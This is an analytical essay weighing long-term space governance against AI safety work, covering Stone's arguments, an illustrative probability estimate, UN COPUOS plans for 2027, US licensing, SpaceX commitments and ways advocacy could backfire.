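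### If AI decides how space is settled

In its own profile of space governance, 80,000 Hours raises the main objection, which is that the scenarios with the most at stake would probably need advanced AI. Whoever controlled that AI would decide what happened in space, or the AI would if nobody controlled it. Helping to give AI good goals would improve the future in space as well, but earlier improvements to space law might have no lasting effect. Work on AI safety is also useful in more possible futures, including those in which industry never leaves Earth.

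Stone replies that this assumes AI will either ruin everything or solve everything, and he describes several futures in between. AI might be aligned with whoever built it rather than with humanity as a whole, or rival powers might each have their own AI. It might be excellent at robotics but poor at giving political advice, or leaders might not trust its advice. An AI that serves one government would help that government take as much of the Solar System as it wanted. So even if researchers solve alignment, someone still has to settle how resources are shared.

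Stone also expects that some conditions already in place when advanced AI arrives will be hard for it to change. These include who holds the lunar poles and the launchers, which institutions exist, and which sensors and weapons are in orbit.

He is right that alignment would not be enough, but that doesn't show that space rules are what is missing. A government that won outright could ignore them. His reply supports work against AI-enabled power grabs at least as well. 80,000 Hours ranks that problem second on its list and says only "a handful of people" work on it, so space governance is little, if at all, more neglected. Space governance is more useful if several powers with advanced AI stay roughly balanced, since each could then hold the others to the rules.

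Stone thinks the case for space governance is stronger if the intelligence explosion comes closer to 2060 than to 2030. By 2060, a small group might already control asteroid mines or lunar factories and could use them to extend its lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse take nearly the opposite view and want early rules because AI may arrive soon. A later date would make the head start Stone describes more plausible, but it would also give governments thirty more years to write rules, and events during that time could undo anything advocates achieve today.

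### A problem or a skill?

Effective altruists often call the problems they choose between "cause areas". In a 2025 post, Stone argued that space governance is better understood as a specialty, like international policy or human resources, than as a cause area. People can use it to help prevent wars, monitor climate change or reduce the risk of vast suffering. On this view, asking whether space governance is more important than AI safety is a bit like asking whether law is more important than medicine. A space lawyer who writes inspection rules for orbital data centers might be doing AI safety work. Stone published the post as an unfinished draft and said he kept changing his mind.

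David T, a commenter who expected to help allocate research grants in the space industry, could see space governance as a rewarding career, but not as one of the ten best ways for a talented person to improve human lives. He objected to 80,000 Hours ranking it above global health. He thought the field's main weakness was tractability. He argued that everyone involved already knows that blowing up satellites is a terrible idea, but great powers test anti-satellite weapons anyway, and more policy papers would not stop them. He also thought debris needed better engineering more than new rules.

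Stone answered that he had not meant to dispute the importance of space governance, which also has other problems to solve. The United States disagrees with China and Russia about how to claim sites for lunar bases, and both sides want to build at the south pole. Mining companies could accidentally change the orbits of asteroids, and he knows of no policy that guards against this. These are good reasons to have space lawyers, but most would apply without transformative AI, and they do little to support starting to divide up the Solar System now.

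### An illustrative estimate

Early work on space rules changes who holds power in the long run only if three conditions hold: events in space, rather than on Earth, determine who holds power; rules made early survive until then; and advocates have improved those rules. The chance that the work succeeds is the product of the three probabilities, each assuming the earlier conditions hold. The numbers below are invented, but both columns are defensible.

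| | Skeptic | Supporter | Supporter's figure ÷ skeptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space decides who holds power | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| Early rules survive | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| Advocates improve those rules | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| All three | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 270 | 3,750 |

The skeptic reaches 2% by starting from Stone and colleagues' 5% estimate for a first mover gaining permanent dominance, roughly halving it in case no large space industry appears, and lowering it a little more because someone may win on Earth first. In a forum exchange, one commenter guessed that growth on Earth could give one country a decisive advantage before any needed to go to space. Stone replied that it was not clear to him that Earth mattered more, but he was open to the possibility that competition for the Solar System matters little. The supporter's 30% includes some futures in which a strong rival could catch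 up with the leader but smaller countries could not.

The skeptic doubts that rules for space would survive the transition to transformative AI, assuming that a dominant power would drop any rule that got in its way. The supporter gives more weight to a gradual transition that leaves several powers able to enforce the rules.

They disagree most about what advocates can achieve. The skeptic notes that powerful governments and companies decide these questions according to their existing interests, regardless of what a dozen researchers recommend. The supporter can cite Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister who proposed eradicating smallpox at the 1958 World Health Assembly. 80,000 Hours mentions him as evidence that one determined person can start a major international program, though most advocates don't hold such a senior position. A supporter might also focus on US policy, which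 one commenter on *Space governance problem profile* considers more open to change than broad international agreements.

If the supporter accepted only the skeptic's figure for advocates' influence, the result would fall from 1 in 270 to about 1 in 13,000. Accepting only the skeptic's figure for survival would lower it to about 1 in 1,300. Influence is also the hardest of the three to estimate, and 80,000 Hours says it is unsure how much progress anyone could make.

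To compare this with AI safety, suppose that the space work takes ten people ten years, or 100 person-years. Suppose also that 1,000 people working on AI safety for ten years would cut the risk of permanent catastrophe by one percentage point, or one in a million per person-year. If better space rules were worth as much as avoiding catastrophe, the space work would need a 1 in 10,000 chance of success to be as valuable per person-year. The supporter's estimate of that chance is about 37 times higher, and the skeptic's is 100 times lower.

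Better rules are probably worth much less than avoiding catastrophe, since people could live well in an unfairly divided Solar System. If they are worth a tenth as much, the supporter's estimate still favors space governance, but only by a factor of about four. With the supporter's figures for space and survival, advocates would then need at least a 1.3% chance of improving the rules for this work to be the better use of effort. With the skeptic's figures, they would need to be certain of success, which is unrealistic.

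The supporter's result looks too high for two reasons. Advocates can raise their chance of success by choosing rules that nobody opposes, such as a clause about distant galaxies, but governments may drop those rules as soon as they start to matter. Advocates could also make things worse by locking in a bad rule. If they have a 5% chance of improving the outcome and a 4% chance of doing equal harm, the net figure is 1%, below the 1.3% they need.

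### The next person and the next hundred

Even if AI safety is the more important problem, it may not be the best place for every additional person. In the discussion of Stone's post, David Manheim agreed that space governance is not where people can do the most good, but thought that devoting a small share of the movement's effort to it could have huge benefits. David T accepted that somebody should study space governance.

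If two problems both have logarithmic returns, the best division of people between them is in proportion to each problem's scale times its solvability. About three people now work on long-term space governance and 1,000 on AI alignment. That split is right if space governance scores 0.3% as high as alignment on scale times solvability. If it scores 2% as high, it should have about 20 people for every 1,000 on alignment. This rough formula is least reliable for very small fields, where 80,000 Hours thinks returns might increase at first.

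On these numbers, it seems defensible to grow the field of space governance to ten or twenty people, but not to move hundreds of AI researchers into it. The first few people could examine whether events on Earth or in space are more likely to decide who holds power, as Stone is already trying to do. That would take little effort, and if the answer were clearly Earth, most of them could move on to something else.

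The choice also depends on who is making it. 80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, which could outweigh many of the differences above. According to Forethought, Chase Hamilton used to advise technology companies on space law and export controls at a global law firm. Someone with that training gives up little by working on space, but a machine learning researcher might give up a lot.

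## What can advocates do now?

Advocates need a decision-maker willing to adopt a rule. A UN agreement could cover every major space power, but it would take years. A national regulator or a company can act sooner, though its rule would bind fewer people and be easier to drop.

### The UN's plans for 2027

COPUOS now has 110 member states and acts only when none of them objects. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that its June 2026 session achieved little. A cash shortage at the UN had cut the meeting from eight days to seven. Delegates argued over the phrase "developing countries", which the United States had rejected in favor of "countries in special situations" and China wanted to keep. They failed to agree on a report, which left COPUOS and its subcommittees without an agreed agenda for 2027.

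The United Nations' Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space can move slowly. On the last afternoon of its 69th session, American and Chinese delegates debated whether the committee had "noted" or "reaffirmed" a point that both thought everyone accepted (machine transcript, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting*, 2026).

The working group on space resources has made more progress. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* sets out a five-year plan that ends in 2027 with "initial recommended principles". COPUOS would have to approve the principles by consensus. The General Assembly might then adopt them in a resolution, which would not be legally binding.

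The group's leaders circulated a first draft in March 2025 and have revised it several times. In April 2026 the group's chair, Steven Freeland, promised a consolidated draft by early September and up to six more meetings before the next yearly session, according to the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*.

The drafts show that members were far apart on the main legal question, whether extracting space resources counts as national appropriation. COPUOS's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* separates ideas that members broadly accept from wording that individual members have proposed. One proposal would declare that extraction "does not inherently constitute" national appropriation, as the Artemis Accords already do. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects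 of Space Resource Activities* (2025) notes that this proposal had not won general support by October 2025. Under the consensus rule, a single country can keep it out of the final text.

Governments may also hold a large conference, UNISPACE IV, in 2027. The UN held the first three in 1968, 1982 and 1999. COPUOS's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* lists space resources among the topics and suggests meeting from 12 to 23 July. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV Non Paper* calls 2027 "a pivotal year" because work on resources, the Moon and sustainability comes together then.

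By the end of the June 2026 session, 30 countries had co-sponsored Italy's proposal for the conference, up from ten in an earlier version, according to UNOOSA's *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space* (2026). The biggest space powers (the United States, China, Russia and India) were not among them, although China said it supported the conference. Members could not reach consensus, so they agreed to decide later by a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline, and then to take the outcome to the General Assembly in the autumn. Austria had offered to pay much of the cost, but other countries would have to cover the rest. Even if members approved the conference that autumn, they would have less than a year to prepare for it.

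MacAskill and Moorhouse's expectation of major new agreements by about 2027 therefore looks too optimistic. The date made sense because the UN's own plans point to the same year, but the only text on resources due by then is a set of recommendations, and COPUOS may not approve even those on time. Members can still agree between sessions, as they did in September when they approved a new chair, according to Adnkronos' *L'Italia confermata alla presidenza del comitato COPUOS delle Nazioni Unite*, but deciding who may own an asteroid is much harder.

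Most UN work on space concerns more immediate problems. According to WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026), the United Arab Emirates told a General Assembly committee in November 2026 that a COPUOS expert group is drafting two recommendations. The first would give satellite operators contact points that other operators can reach around the clock, and the second would improve the sharing of orbital data. The group had failed to agree on its draft in June.

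Advocates would do better to ask COPUOS for information and inspection than for shares of the Solar System. Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty already commits states to tell the UN and the public about the nature, location and results of their space activities, as far as is practicable. Governments could agree that this includes reporting any self-replicating machinery in space. Mining companies would object to revealing trade secrets, and the United States and China might both resist on security grounds. A recommendation might take two or three years, and a treaty far longer. Advocates could count it as a success when a country with a lunar factory starts reporting regularly. UNOOSA would need more staff to handle the reports, since it already struggles to keep its register of space objects up to date, according to Martinez.

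### Getting one clause through the UN

Advocates could, for example, propose this sentence for the new principles: "States should not authorize missions designed to establish settlements or self-copying machinery beyond the Solar System until COPUOS has agreed on a procedure for approving them." MacAskill and Moorhouse think a clause of this kind might pass without objection.

Advocates have already missed the easiest time to contribute. In July 2024, UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2024) invited member states and permanent observers (organizations that can attend and submit papers but not block decisions) to suggest elements for the first draft. UNOOSA's page lists contributions from 18 countries, but not the United States, and from six observer organizations, none of which works mainly on AI.

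Advocates would now need a member state to propose the sentence. They could apply to become observers, as four organizations did in 2026, but working through an existing observer would be quicker. Moon Village Association's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how the association brought together governments, companies and universities to write a framework for lunar activities. Since January 2023, the association has used its observer status to promote the framework in COPUOS. In 2026, delegates were still discussing whether to have an international mechanism for the Moon.

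The sponsor would have to explain why a text about mining should mention other stars. They could argue that a self-copying probe would have to mine wherever it landed. They could also point to the opening of COPUOS's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities*, which in May 2025 included a passage on stewardship for "present and future generations", though that passage was in square brackets, which the UN uses to mark wording that members have not agreed on.

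If everything went well, the sentence could pass by the end of 2027.

| Step | Earliest date | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A member proposes the sentence to the working group | Early 2027 | Nobody, but others can keep it in brackets |
| The working group and the Legal Subcommittee accept it | Spring 2027 | Any member |
| COPUOS approves the principles | Mid-2027 | Any member |
| The General Assembly adopts them | Late 2027 | A majority of those voting |

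The main obstacle is that COPUOS decides by consensus. If each of its 110 members had a 99% chance of accepting the sentence, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 33% (0.99¹¹⁰). With the 28 members COPUOS had when it negotiated the Outer Space Treaty, the chance would be 75%. Countries don't decide independently, since many follow their allies. But a country can also block a sentence it doesn't mind in order to win something else.

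The most likely objection is that the sentence falls outside the working group's subject. Advocates could then use another part of the group's mandate, identifying areas for further work, to propose that its final report recommend that COPUOS discuss missions beyond the Solar System. That recommendation would commit nobody to anything, so it has a much better chance of being accepted.

A sponsor could also bypass COPUOS and propose the sentence directly to the General Assembly. In October 2025, Russia and five other countries submitted their own resolution on space there, alongside the one from the COPUOS chair, according to UNOOSA's *General Assembly 80th Session* (2025). The Assembly can adopt resolutions by majority vote, so no single country could block the sentence. But a resolution would do little to restrain the main space powers if they had voted against it.

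Even if adopted, the sentence would not be binding. The General Assembly's 1963 declaration of principles on outer space is an encouraging precedent. Governments turned most of it into the Outer Space Treaty a little over three years later, when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty. Without a similar push, the sentence would be most useful as a model for national licenses.

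### Washington and other capitals

In an EA Forum comment on 80,000 Hours' profile, an aerospace engineer argued that US policy is easier to act on than broad international agreements. The history of anti-satellite tests supports this. In April 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth. It gave up little, since it had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite this way. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution calling on all countries to make the same promise. China and Russia voted against it, so the promise has spread mainly among countries unlikely to run such tests.

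The US government licenses launches and radio links, but no agency has clear authority over what a company does on the Moon after landing. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose a process for approving such activities. Advocates in Washington could ask the department to require companies to report self-copying machinery and ensure that uncrewed craft can receive later instructions.

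Companies that want quick approvals and officials who worry about falling behind China would oppose both conditions. An agency might need one to three years to write the rule, and the next president could repeal it. Advocates could consider the effort a success if the conditions appeared in licenses and survived a change of administration.

The 2015 law on space resources would be harder to change. Companies that hoped to mine asteroids lobbied for it, and Congress passed it about sixteen months after members introduced an early version. No industry would support a law limiting the same rights. But Congress might not need to amend the 2015 law, which protects only resources that companies obtain in line with the country's international obligations. If the United States joined a treaty that limited extraction, Americans would have no right under the law to keep what they took beyond the limit.

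Advocates can use the Artemis Accords to involve other governments without anyone having to ratify a treaty. Signatories have agreed to consult one another periodically and to use their experience to help develop international rules on space resources. A small signatory could propose that members let one another visit their lunar equipment and share data on how fast the amount of it is growing. It might get an answer within a year or two, but the proposal would need American support. China and Russia are outside the Accords, so even under a good arrangement the United States would not see what its main rivals were building.

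### Companies that own both rockets and AI

SpaceX is the most important company for advocates to approach because it owns xAI and carries most of the mass put into orbit. Advocates could start by asking it to promise not to launch self-replicating machinery, for itself or for a customer, unless a government has specifically approved it. This would cost SpaceX almost nothing today. A bigger request would be for it to adopt a version of the Windfall Clause that covers income from space, including its subsidiaries' income.

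SpaceX's leaders would probably oppose anything that gave outsiders a say over settlement. In 2020 the company added a clause to Starlink's terms of service calling Mars a "free planet" where no government on Earth has authority. Elon Musk controlled most of SpaceX's votes before its share sale in June 2026, so other shareholders would have had little power to make the company accept a promise he disliked. Lenders or large customers might have more influence, since they could make the promise a condition of a contract. One such customer is NASA, which buys launches and lunar landers from both SpaceX and Blue Origin.

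A company could sign such a promise within months, but it might drop it once money was at stake. In 2019 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. A promise about space would be stronger if somebody outside the company could sue to enforce it, or if changing it required an independent body's consent, so a press release alone would not count as success.

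### Research and training

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on the legal framework for property claims in space. It also recommends raising awareness now, so that officials need less time to catch up when they have to decide. The organizations doing this work are small.

Forethought has produced the most detailed research, including the cost estimates for lock-out, the study of orbital data centers and the nightwatchman proposal. Chase Hamilton argued in a 2022 article in the *Duke Law & Technology Review* that unrestrained space development could increase the risk of human extinction, and suggested limiting access to space along the lines of the Moon Agreement. Hamilton is setting up a new organization with Jordan Stone. The Center for Space Governance, a nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, has mainly produced research and policy papers. As far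 as is publicly known, none of them has persuaded a government to adopt a rule on the long-term questions.

Proposals can be dropped before the UN adopts a final text, as happened in an earlier attempt. In 2022, some effective altruists saw the UN's planned Summit of the Future as an opportunity. One proposal was for a committee of experts to report every ten years on coming technologies and conflicts in space. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, world leaders asked COPUOS to discuss new frameworks for space traffic, debris and resources, but they did not create the committee.

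Space lawyers already write the papers that delegates read, so briefing them about AI may be the easiest useful step. The International Institute of Space Law (IISL) recruited 12 members from seven countries to analyze Article XI, with the chair of the relevant COPUOS working group as an adviser, and submitted their paper to the 2026 Legal Subcommittee. A similar group could examine how existing law would apply to machines that double in number every year.

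Training courses are another way to reach lawyers and officials. The UN planned a space law training mission to Kenya for November 2026, according to Space in Africa's *African Nations Set Out Bold Space Agendas at COPUOS 69th Session* (2026). The IISL also runs a yearly competition in which law students argue an invented space dispute. Advocates could suggest a case about a self-copying mine. Writing that one case would get hundreds of future space lawyers thinking about the problem, though the results would take years to show. One sign of success would be government lawyers raising the issue unprompted.

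### How advocacy could backfire

Advocates could make the AI race more dangerous by telling governments how much there is to win in space, so they should choose carefully what to emphasize. They can explain why lunar factories should be open to inspectors without mentioning ten billion galaxies. Leading with galaxies might also make officials dismiss the whole subject as science fiction.

Negotiations can also provoke the claims they are meant to prevent. While governments were negotiating the law of the sea in the 1970s, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries claimed fishing zones extending 200 miles from their coasts. The 1982 convention accepted zones of that width, which now cover more than a third of the ocean. Claims in space can be even easier to make. In 2021 Rwanda notified the UN agency that coordinates satellite frequencies of plans for more than 300,000 satellites,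 far more than anyone had launched. If companies expected a new rule to protect existing users, they would have good reason to file plans or land equipment before it took effect.

Under Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can support a claim to territory. Negotiators on space could adopt a similar rule by announcing at the start of talks that nothing done after that date would earn anyone a larger share. This would remove one reason to hurry, though a company could still occupy a good site.

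A quick agreement could also lock in a bad rule. Advocates who want any agreement at all by 2027 might welcome the proposed wording that extraction is not inherently appropriation, but a future company could cite it to defend taking Mercury apart. Advocates who cannot keep the wording out should ask for a second sentence that limits the principle to extraction up to a specified mass and requires governments to agree on new terms before anyone extracts more.
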